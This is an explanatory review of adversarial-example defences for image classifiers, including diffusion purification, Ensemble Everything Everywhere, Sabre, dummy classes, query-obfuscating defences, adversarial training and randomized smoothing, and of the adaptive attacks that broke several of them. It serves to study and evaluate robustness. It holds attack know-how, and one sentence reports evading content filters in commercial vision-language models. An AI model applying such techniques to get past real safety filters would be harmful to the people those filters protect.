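BPDA with the identity function broke PixelDefend. When Nie and colleagues used the same approach with EOT against DiffPure, accuracy was still 81.40 percent. Attacks with exact gradients later brought it more than 30 points lower, so anyone who relied on BPDA would have overestimated the defence.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain the difference by comparing what purifiers do to unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image only slightly, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion purifier visibly changes even a clean image. Its network processes many pixels together, so a small change to one pixel may disappear or show up somewhere else, and the identity function captures neither effect.

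Wang and colleagues also measured how much this matters by creating adversarial images with a small diffusion purifier that used three denoising steps, then testing them on other purifiers in front of the same classifier. The images came from a set similar to ImageNet, and the perturbation budget was 4/255. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Purifier attacked | Identity function (BPDA) | Gradient through the small purifier |
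|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 63.6 |

Both attacks averaged over several runs, so the second column shows the effect of using a real gradient. The real gradient raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points against the two filters and by 48 percentage points against DiffPure.

### Cleaning, compression or randomness?

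DiffPure still keeps over 40 percent accuracy under these attacks, and researchers disagree about why. Nie and colleagues argued that the noise washes out the perturbation. But they tried a version that adds noise only at the start and then denoises without randomness. Its accuracy was 39.86 percent, compared with 70.64 percent for the normal version, and they suspected that the lack of randomness made it easier to attack.

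Liu and colleagues tested this idea by telling the attacker in advance which random numbers the defence would use. A real attacker would know them only if the random seed leaked, but the test separates cleaning from unpredictability. They used a purifier like DiffPure with a smaller network:

| What the attacker knows besides the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.27 |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41 |
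| The noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

An undefended classifier scores 0, so by this measure cleaning alone protects about 17 percent of the images, and a stronger attack might lower that figure. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers are robust mainly because an attacker cannot find the change to an image that works best against the noise in a particular run. When they averaged the gradient over 128 known sets of noise, the resulting change raised the loss much less than a change made for one known set. This suggests that no single small change works well against all the sets.

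However, random noise protects an image only some of the time. If an adversarial image gets past the purifier on 30 percent of runs, an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The robust accuracies above therefore do not apply to an attacker who can keep trying.

Randomness during denoising may also matter less than the first results suggested. With exact gradients, Li and colleagues measured 45.83 percent for a purifier that adds fresh noise at each of 100 steps, and 41.21 percent for one that adds noise only at the start. The 31-point gap in the original paper therefore probably came mostly from an attack that handled the random version badly.

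Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that purifiers act somewhat like lossy compression. They added random noise to images and measured how each pixel value of the purified output changed. A purifier that restored the original would give nearly the same output despite the noise, but relatively few pixel values were that stable. More often, the output shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered the input, so the purifier had discarded the noise without recovering the original value. The pixel values that still responded to the input overlapped between filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers, which may be why the attacks above transferred so well. But these measurements used random noise, and a purifier may respond differently to a change designed to survive it.

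Training the diffusion model on adversarial images can improve cleaning. Li and colleagues' method, ADBM, trains the model to turn a noisy adversarial image into the clean original, and raised accuracy from 42.2 to 47.7 percent in the five-step setting. Liu and colleagues' version raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93 to 55.76 percent under their stronger attack. Their version also helped when the attacker knew all the noise, so at least part of the gain came from better cleaning.

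### Would more computation break it?

On CIFAR-10, making the PGD attack larger seems to lower DiffPure's accuracy very little. Li and colleagues doubled the number of runs from 20 to 40 and measured an accuracy of 45.64 percent, then doubled the PGD steps to 400 and measured 46.16 percent. Both are within the error of the original 45.83 percent. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more and more slowly as they averaged more runs. A larger PGD attack is therefore unlikely to bring DiffPure's accuracy near zero, but a different kind of attack still might. Accuracy under the ensemble-diversity defence also seemed to level off against PGD before another attack broke the defence.

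The evidence is weaker for larger images. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' purifier fell from 46.92 percent under 20 PGD steps with 10 runs each to 35.31 percent under 200 steps with 20 runs. The stronger attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, so few teams will try one several times larger. An attacker who needs only one image would need about 1.3 hours on one card.

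Newer purifiers can take less computation to test. Nguyen and colleagues' NADD adds more noise than DiffPure and steers the image towards a random point near the input, close enough to keep the object but far enough away to avoid rebuilding the perturbation. It needs at most 38 steps, so the full gradient fits in memory, and it purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, against 4.13 for DiffPure. They report a record robust accuracy of 44.23 percent on ImageNet at 4/255. However, they measured it with AutoAttack, which had overestimated the robustness of earlier purifiers, and their PGD attack on ImageNet used only 20 steps. They suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks, which fits Liu and colleagues' account better than the idea that noise washes out the perturbation.

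An attacker may not need the computationally demanding gradient. Li and colleagues found that images made to fool an undefended classifier hardly affected DiffPure, which kept 91.49 percent accuracy on photographs of house numbers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary PGD succeeded against DiffPure only 6 percent of the time. But their attack through a three-step purifier succeeded 63.6 percent of the time and took 2.3 minutes of computation per image. It required knowledge of the classifier behind DiffPure, but no access to DiffPure itself.

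## Ensemble Everything Everywhere and other defences tested since 2024

Part of the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers comes from noise that the attacker cannot predict. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined such noise with low-resolution copies of the image and votes from a network's inner layers. It reported robust accuracies of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at the usual budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71 and 42.67 percent, and the new defence needed no adversarial training. An outside evaluation later reduced the robust accuracy of a released version to 11.3 percent on CIFAR-10.

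### How the defence works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their idea from human vision. People never judge an object from a single still frame, because their eyes make small jittering movements, and the eye's resolution falls off away from the centre. The classifier receives four copies of each image, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, all scaled back to the same size and stacked. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. The network learns to classify the whole stack at once.

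The defence also uses the network's inner layers. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's output and found that an ordinary attack changes the predictions from only the last few layers. If the attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the linear classifiers on most of the earlier layers still classify it as a dog. Attacks aimed at early or middle layers likewise affected mainly those layers.

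Averaging the layers' predictions would waste this advantage, because an attacker could fool one layer so strongly that it outvotes the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax instead, which has three steps:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives to that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

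Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog has fooled the last of four layers. Each cell below lists invented logits for dog, car and ship, in that order.

| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −4, 0 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −2 |
| 4 (fooled) | 1, 20, 2 | −19, 0, −18 | −19, 0, −15 |
| **Combined** | mean: 4, **6.5**, 1.5 | | third-highest: **0**, −3, −2 |

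The average picks "car" because of a single logit of 20. CrossMax picks "dog", and raising that logit to 200 would make no difference.

The same table shows how CrossMax interferes with gradients. Three layers rank "dog" first, and step 1 turns each of their top logits into 0. The score for "dog" therefore stays at 0 under any small change, and its gradient is zero. The score for "car" comes from layer 3 alone. If the attacker raises layer 3's logit for "car" by 1.5, its entry rises from −3 to −1.5, but the third-highest value is now the −2 from layer 1. The score therefore rises by only 1, and its gradient now depends on layer 1 instead of layer 3. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect, which they compared to a game of cat and mouse.

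On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies alone gave 41 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the layers raised this to 53 percent, and combining three such networks raised it to 72. Each figure comes from 128 images, so its sampling error is about four points.

### Why readable gradients looked convincing

An attack on an ordinary classifier produces a change that looks like static. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image, followed their network's gradient towards "apple" for 400 steps, and got a recognisable apple. When they attacked a photograph of a pear, the change added an edge that split the pear into two apples. Another attack turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. The idea is attractive because, if the easiest way to make a network classify an image as an apple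 is to draw one, an invisible change should not be enough.

However, the attacks on photographs could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit. They show where the gradient leads over a long distance, but a small change may still fool the classifier. In the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan got readable images from ordinary pretrained classifiers, which are not robust, by building the change from several resolutions and adding noise and shifts. This weakens the argument too, because the readable gradients of their own network may come from the same techniques.

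They also checked for gradient masking by replacing the ranking in step 3 of CrossMax with a plain average. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.81 to 39.06 percent, and they argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger fall. But both versions kept the random noise and the first two steps of CrossMax, so the check could not reveal masking caused by these.

### The evaluation, stage by stage

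In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions both masked the gradients severely. The loss surface was full of spikes, as it had been for k-Winners-Take-All. They also ran a unit test of the attack, using Zimmermann and colleagues' approach of planting adversarial examples for an attack to find. The attack passed only 60 percent of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

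They then improved the attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 10 runs because the defence is random.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD | 54.0 |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 |
| Averaging over the random noise (EOT) | 27.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had relied on. The largest drop in accuracy came when Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the network without CrossMax and transferred the results. The transferred examples beat the direct attack by more than 20 points. A transferred attack beating a direct one is among the five warning signs from 2018, and it suggests that CrossMax had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find. The final accuracy of 11.3 percent, measured on 100 images, has a sampling error of about three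 points and is close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of the paper wrongly reported even lower accuracies, 4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, tried to reproduce the attack, got inconsistent results, and traced them to the attackers' code.

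The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel within 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255) of its value in the round's starting image. But each new round treated the previous round's output as the original image, so a pixel value of 100 could reach 108 after the first round, 116 after the second and 124 after the third. Fort measured largest changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 after the first four rounds, and a change of 83 in one finished image. Zhang and colleagues put the total change at about ten times the budget of 8, and 20 full rounds could in principle have made it 20 times.

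Fort reported the bug in December 2024. The attack paper's first author agreed the same day, and Tramèr, its senior author, apologised publicly two days later. The corrected attack still removes most of the defence's measured robustness, so the paper's main conclusion holds, but as with SAP, the evidence originally published for it was faulty.

After the error, Zhang and colleagues recommended checking finished adversarial examples with a separate script. Such a script can load the original and altered images, measure the distance between them and classify them with the defended model. Because it shares no code with the attack, a mistake in the attack's clipping would not carry over into the check.

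Fort maintains that the defence has real robustness. He says that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration version, and that in preliminary results a stronger network using all 54 layers kept more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks within the budget. A score near 20 percent is less than half of the 48 percent first reported, and well below what adversarially trained networks had already achieved.

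He also argues that some successful attacks change which class people see in the image. At a lecture in Lausanne he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. If the true class has changed, the image is no longer an adversarial example and the network made no mistake. But two images and a short list of answers cannot show how often this happens, and CIFAR images are so small that people may find some of them ambiguous even without an attack.

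### Sabre and its four versions

More often the bug is in the defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, which filters noise out of an input before classifying it. A leading security conference had accepted the Sabre paper, which claimed that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time.

Some of the reported results could not have come from a correct evaluation. Sabre kept about 93 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, although that budget allows an attacker to turn every image into the same flat grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57 percent without an attack to 95.68 percent under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 screenshots of the paper and a checklist for evaluations, and the model identified both problems.

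Sabre's inventors responded to each break by releasing new code, and Carlini broke every version with a very small change to the attack:

| Version | Problem with the gradients | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needless use of BPDA | Remove it | 0 |
| 2 | Faulty rounding step | Add BPDA | 0 |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels | Skip the rounding when computing gradients | 0 |
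| 4 | Cause unknown | Step in the opposite direction | 4 |

In the first version, the filter already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation replaced it with the gradient of the identity function, which was much worse.

The second version contained a rounding function that its inventors had tried to make differentiable. For a value $x$ that the code rounds to a whole number, it computed

$$x - \big[(1+e)\,x - \lfloor x \rfloor\big] + c = \lfloor x \rfloor - e\,x + c,$$

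where $e$ is a small positive constant and $c$ is 0 or 1 depending on which way $x$ rounds. Between jumps the slope is $-e$. Proper rounding goes up as $x$ goes up, but this gradient tells the attacker that the output goes down, so PGD walks away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had seen. He had to test this version on a network he trained himself, because the inventors had not yet released theirs.

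In their reply, Sabre's inventors said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. They also defended the result at a budget of 0.5 by arguing that no attack is guaranteed to find the changes that must exist. Attacks can indeed miss those changes, but a classifier is robust at a given budget only if no such changes exist.

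### Dummy classes

A defence can also exploit the success criterion of standard attacks. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUCAT, which gives each class a "dummy" twin, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. Training steers ordinary pictures of dogs towards "dog" and adversarial ones towards "dummy dog", and in use the defence converts "dummy dog" back to "dog". The researchers hoped to avoid making the network treat clean and attacked images alike, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Added to ordinary adversarial training, DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92 to 88.81 percent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74 to 58.61 percent.

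*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why AutoAttack overestimates this defence's robustness. Suppose the logits are 6 for "dog", 3 for "dummy dog" and 2 for "cat". An ordinary attack tries to get any other output above "dog", and the dummy is the easiest to raise. The logits might become 2, 7 and 3, so "dummy dog" wins and the defence turns it back into "dog". To succeed, the attacker has to bring both "dog" and "dummy dog" below some third class.

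With $K$ real classes, class $y$ has its dummy at position $y+K$. DAWA raises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\alpha\, L(y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

where $z$ stands for the logits, $L(k)$ is the loss when $k$ is taken as the correct label, and $c$ sets how sharply the weight shifts. Most of the weight goes to whichever of the two has the higher logit, so the attack cannot push one down by letting the other rise unchecked. It overtook AutoAttack's 4,900 steps after three. With 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 29.52 percent.

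This is 17 points lower than the accuracy under AutoAttack of a network given the same adversarial training without dummy classes. As with thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, adding dummy classes appears to have made the network less robust. DUCAT also did worse than plain training under DAWA when combined with two other forms of adversarial training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues assumed that a white-box attacker would not know which dummy class is paired with each real class, arguing that the pairing is not part of the network and need not follow any order. But an attacker who has the network can probably recover the pairing easily. In training, the target for each clean picture of a dog is 75 percent "dog" and 25 percent "dummy dog", so the attacker can run a few dog pictures through the network and see which dummy class scores highest.

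### Attackers who can only send queries

Some defences aim only at black-box attackers and leave the classifier itself unchanged. A common query attack makes a random change to an image, asks the model for its scores, and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the runner-up has shrunk. A defence from 2022, AAA, reports false scores to such an attacker without changing the label. Its linear version replaces a true lead $m$ with

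$$2\tau\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor + \tau - m.$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true lead of 5 is reported as 1, and a true lead of 4 is reported as 2. An attacker who reduces the true lead from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported lead grow and discards the change.

An attacker's obvious response is to keep changes that raise the reported lead. To counter this, a second version of AAA, called AAA-sine, reverses the reported score in some stretches and not in others. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, attacked AAA-sine by lowering the reported lead until the attack stopped making progress, then raising it until the attack got stuck again, and so on. They also proposed a replacement, DLD, in which the reported score jumps between rising and falling branches so often that neither direction is reliable for long.

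They tested these defences on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with 2,500 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The table gives the percentage that one of their networks still classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, and does so less often as the attack goes on.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Alternating | Sometimes accepting worse |
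|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| AAA-linear | 79.9 | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| AAA-sine | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| DLD | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.3 |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 66.3 percent. But the attack that produced this figure is weak, since it left 61.5 percent of the pictures correctly classified even without a defence. A better attack on DLD may therefore exist. Fu and colleagues point out that DLD has no effect on attacks that use only the label. An attacker with the model's weights could ignore it too.

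In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) give the defender a better chance by letting the defence adapt too. They study attackers who see only labels and send long series of similar queries, which a defence called Blacklight tries to detect. An earlier attack, OARS, got past Blacklight by adjusting its queries whenever the defence rejected one. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tuned both the attack and the defence with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Their attacker bypassed Blacklight without needing to know which queries it had rejected, and their adaptive defence withstood OARS completely.

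They conclude that defences which monitor and respond to queries are necessary against these attackers, but that adaptive attackers will get past any such defence that stays fixed. The success against OARS is encouraging for defenders, although OARS depends on Blacklight's rejections and was not designed to attack the new defence. The result also applies only where the defender controls access to the model, because someone who has a copy can test it privately, where the defence cannot monitor their queries.

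### Recent noise-based defences

New defences based on noise continue to appear. Two of them, DRIFT and DIGN, have high reported robustness to adaptive attacks, but their own inventors designed those attacks. AAA-sine's inventors also said it could resist adaptive attackers, but it lost 20 points after a simple change of tactics. Outside testers of DRIFT and DIGN could start with the two steps that exposed the weakness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere: averaging over more of the noise, and transferring adversarial examples from a version with part of the defence removed.

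## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the defences that have lasted

Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and dummy classes each appear to have made an adversarially trained network less robust. Adversarial training has held up. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their hardest attack. In April 2026 RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, listed their model at 44.04 percent, so almost nine years of better attacks had lowered its accuracy by less than two points. Adversarial training has no proof of robustness, so it is a heuristic defence that has survived. Randomized smoothing, from about the same time, has a proof, but only for small changes to the input. Both methods now have counterparts for quantum classifiers.

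### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead makes the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If training brings the inner maximum close to zero for an image, the loss is small for every change within the budget, so the image has no adversarial examples left.

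Gradient masking makes high-loss points harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but it doesn't lower the loss there. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at an image and 5 at another point within the perturbation budget. A masking defence flattens or scrambles the slope between them, so PGD doesn't find the second point, but the loss there is still 5 and an adversarial example transferred from another model can reach it. Adversarial training finds that point and changes the weights to reduce the loss there.

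Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
2. Replace the images with the results, but keep the true labels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on these altered images, as in ordinary training.

The last step treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. At the exact maximum, a small shift in $\delta$ hardly affects the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial images still fell steadily.

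This approximation is also why the method has no proof of robustness, since training can only remove the adversarial examples that the inner attack finds. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step attack FGSM at a large perturbation budget, it overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes and had no robustness against PGD. Talluri notes that even TRADES, a popular variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, can mask gradients under some settings.

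The network trained with PGD showed no such symptoms. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty steps, so the iterative attacks were stronger than the one-step attack. These white-box attacks were also stronger than a black-box attack using PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which left accuracy at 64.2 percent.

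Robustness also requires a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the training images, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn the task from unaltered images.

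### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The figure of 44.04 percent comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test that needs no tuning, because badly chosen settings had made many evaluations unreliable. They blamed ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy.

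Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. As defensive distillation showed, its gradient vanishes when the logits are very large. Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on the logits' scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 3 and 2, the loss is −0.75. Logits of 600, 300 and 200 also give −0.75, so inflating the logits no longer hides anything.

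AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss aims at nine wrong classes, one after another.
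- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two of them, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

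Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the public ranking *RobustBench* around AutoAttack. They excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input. These rules keep out thermometer encoding, DiffPure and Defense-GAN, among others. They said no standard attack tests such defences reliably, and offered to relax the rules if one appeared.

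The ranking has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which can be lower than AutoAttack's result. For example, AutoAttack reduced one k-Winners-Take-All network to 18.50 percent accuracy, but Square Attack had done much better than the white-box attacks, a warning sign that stronger attacks might reduce the accuracy further. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once helped to reduce it to 7.40 percent.

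These are some of the entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026, in percent:

| Training method | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 59.53 |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |
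| With 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

Much of the progress since 2018 came from more data and larger networks, while the basic objective stayed the same. The network with 73.71 percent comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It still seems to hold the record. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected all 98 models in this part of the ranking and found none from after 2024.

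*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure outside the ranking, 76.63 percent, for a randomised defence that needs no adversarial training. But that result comes from the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which left DiffPure with almost 17 points more accuracy than PGD did. The figure is weak evidence until someone outside the project has attacked the defence.

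### Add-ons that AutoAttack overrates

MeanSparse shows how a defence can gain on AutoAttack without becoming more robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a finished adversarially trained network and insert an extra step before each activation function. For every channel, meaning one kind of feature that the network computes, they measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. The new step then turns a feature value $a$ into

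$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, a value of 0.2 becomes 0 and a value of 0.3 is unchanged. The inventors reasoned that small variations around the most common values carry little information about the class, so blocking them should leave an attacker less to exploit while hardly affecting clean accuracy.

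The slope is zero inside the flattened band. This would have interfered with training, so Amini and colleagues add the step only afterwards. The zero slope also hinders gradient-based attacks, in a milder form of the rounding problem that BPDA was invented to solve.

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise the record network's accuracy by 1.57 points. Under Auto-PGD with BPDA, an attack adapted to MeanSparse, accuracy was 73.10 percent, 0.61 points below the network without MeanSparse. On an earlier network, MeanSparse likewise raised accuracy from 71.07 to 72.08 percent under AutoAttack, but accuracy was only 68.94 percent under the adapted attack. Bunzel's benchmark uses the AutoAttack figures and still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model.

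SODEF, the defence whose robustness the adjoint method had overstated, is a more extreme case. It scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58 percent for the network it was built on. When the evaluation also included adversarial examples transferred from that network, SODEF's score fell to 64.20 percent. Anyone testing an add-on defence already has the underlying network, so this check takes little effort.

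### What adversarial training costs

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models had a mean clean accuracy 12.01 points below that of the best standard classifier, which reaches 99.50 percent. Some of this gap reflects older or smaller designs. The mean gap to ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design was 7.59 points. The ten most robust models were 5.85 points below the best standard classifier. The record network gets 6.3 percent of unaltered images wrong, about 13 times as many as the best standard classifier. On CIFAR-100, the mean gap to similar designs was 17.47 points.

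Training also takes far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step inner attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Training their record-setting network took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations on a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

They used hundreds of training runs to predict how much further scaling could go. For $N$ weights and $D$ training images, with perfect synthetic images, their formula for the loss is

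$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The formula helped them train a network that was about one percentage point more robust than the previous record network with the same computation. Their network had 79 million weights instead of 267 million and was trained on more images. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which they estimate would run for 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

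Part of the remaining 10 percent may be impossible to reach. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record network, and judged that 727 of them no longer showed the original class. In 39 percent of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46 percent. These judgements support Fort's argument that some successful attacks change what an image shows, and suggest that this happens for roughly 7 percent of the test set. However, three people from the same team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network, not the people.

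Nobody has shown that the method scales to much larger systems at an acceptable cost. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial vision-language models and say that visual robustness is still largely unsolved. They made hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters, with success rates from 22 to 100 percent across six models.

A network trained against one kind of change may also be vulnerable to another. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 never changes a single value by 0.5, but an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is allowed to. RobustBench ranks networks for the two norms separately, and rotations or changes of colour can exceed both budgets. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when attacks went slightly over that budget.

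The same MNIST network appeared to resist $\ell_2$ changes of up to 4.5. Changes that large can confuse people, and an undefended network fails at about 1.45 on average. Since the test relied on PGD, gradient masking is a likelier explanation than real robustness.

### A classifier that takes a vote over noise

DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it and classifies the result. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this vote into a certified defence with an exact radius. For any base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

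$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If an attacker moves $x$ by much less than the noise, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. The proof works out how much it can change.

Suppose $f$ returns class A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and the attacker adds $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about $f$, so they look for the classifier that fits $p_A$ but loses the most votes for A after the shift. Let $t$ be the distance of a noisy copy from $x$, measured along the direction of $\delta$. The shift multiplies the density of noisy copies at that point by

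$$\exp\left(\frac{2t\|\delta\|_2 - \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows with $t$. The worst classifier therefore returns A up to some value of $t$ and another label for everything beyond it. Its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$.

Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. Before the shift, $t$ follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a share $p_A$ of the copies lies below a boundary at $t = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The attack moves the centre of the bell curve to $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves A with a share of

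$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half, so that A still wins the vote, exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

If the runner-up's share $p_B$ is also known, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. Earlier proofs for the same method gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these shares alone.

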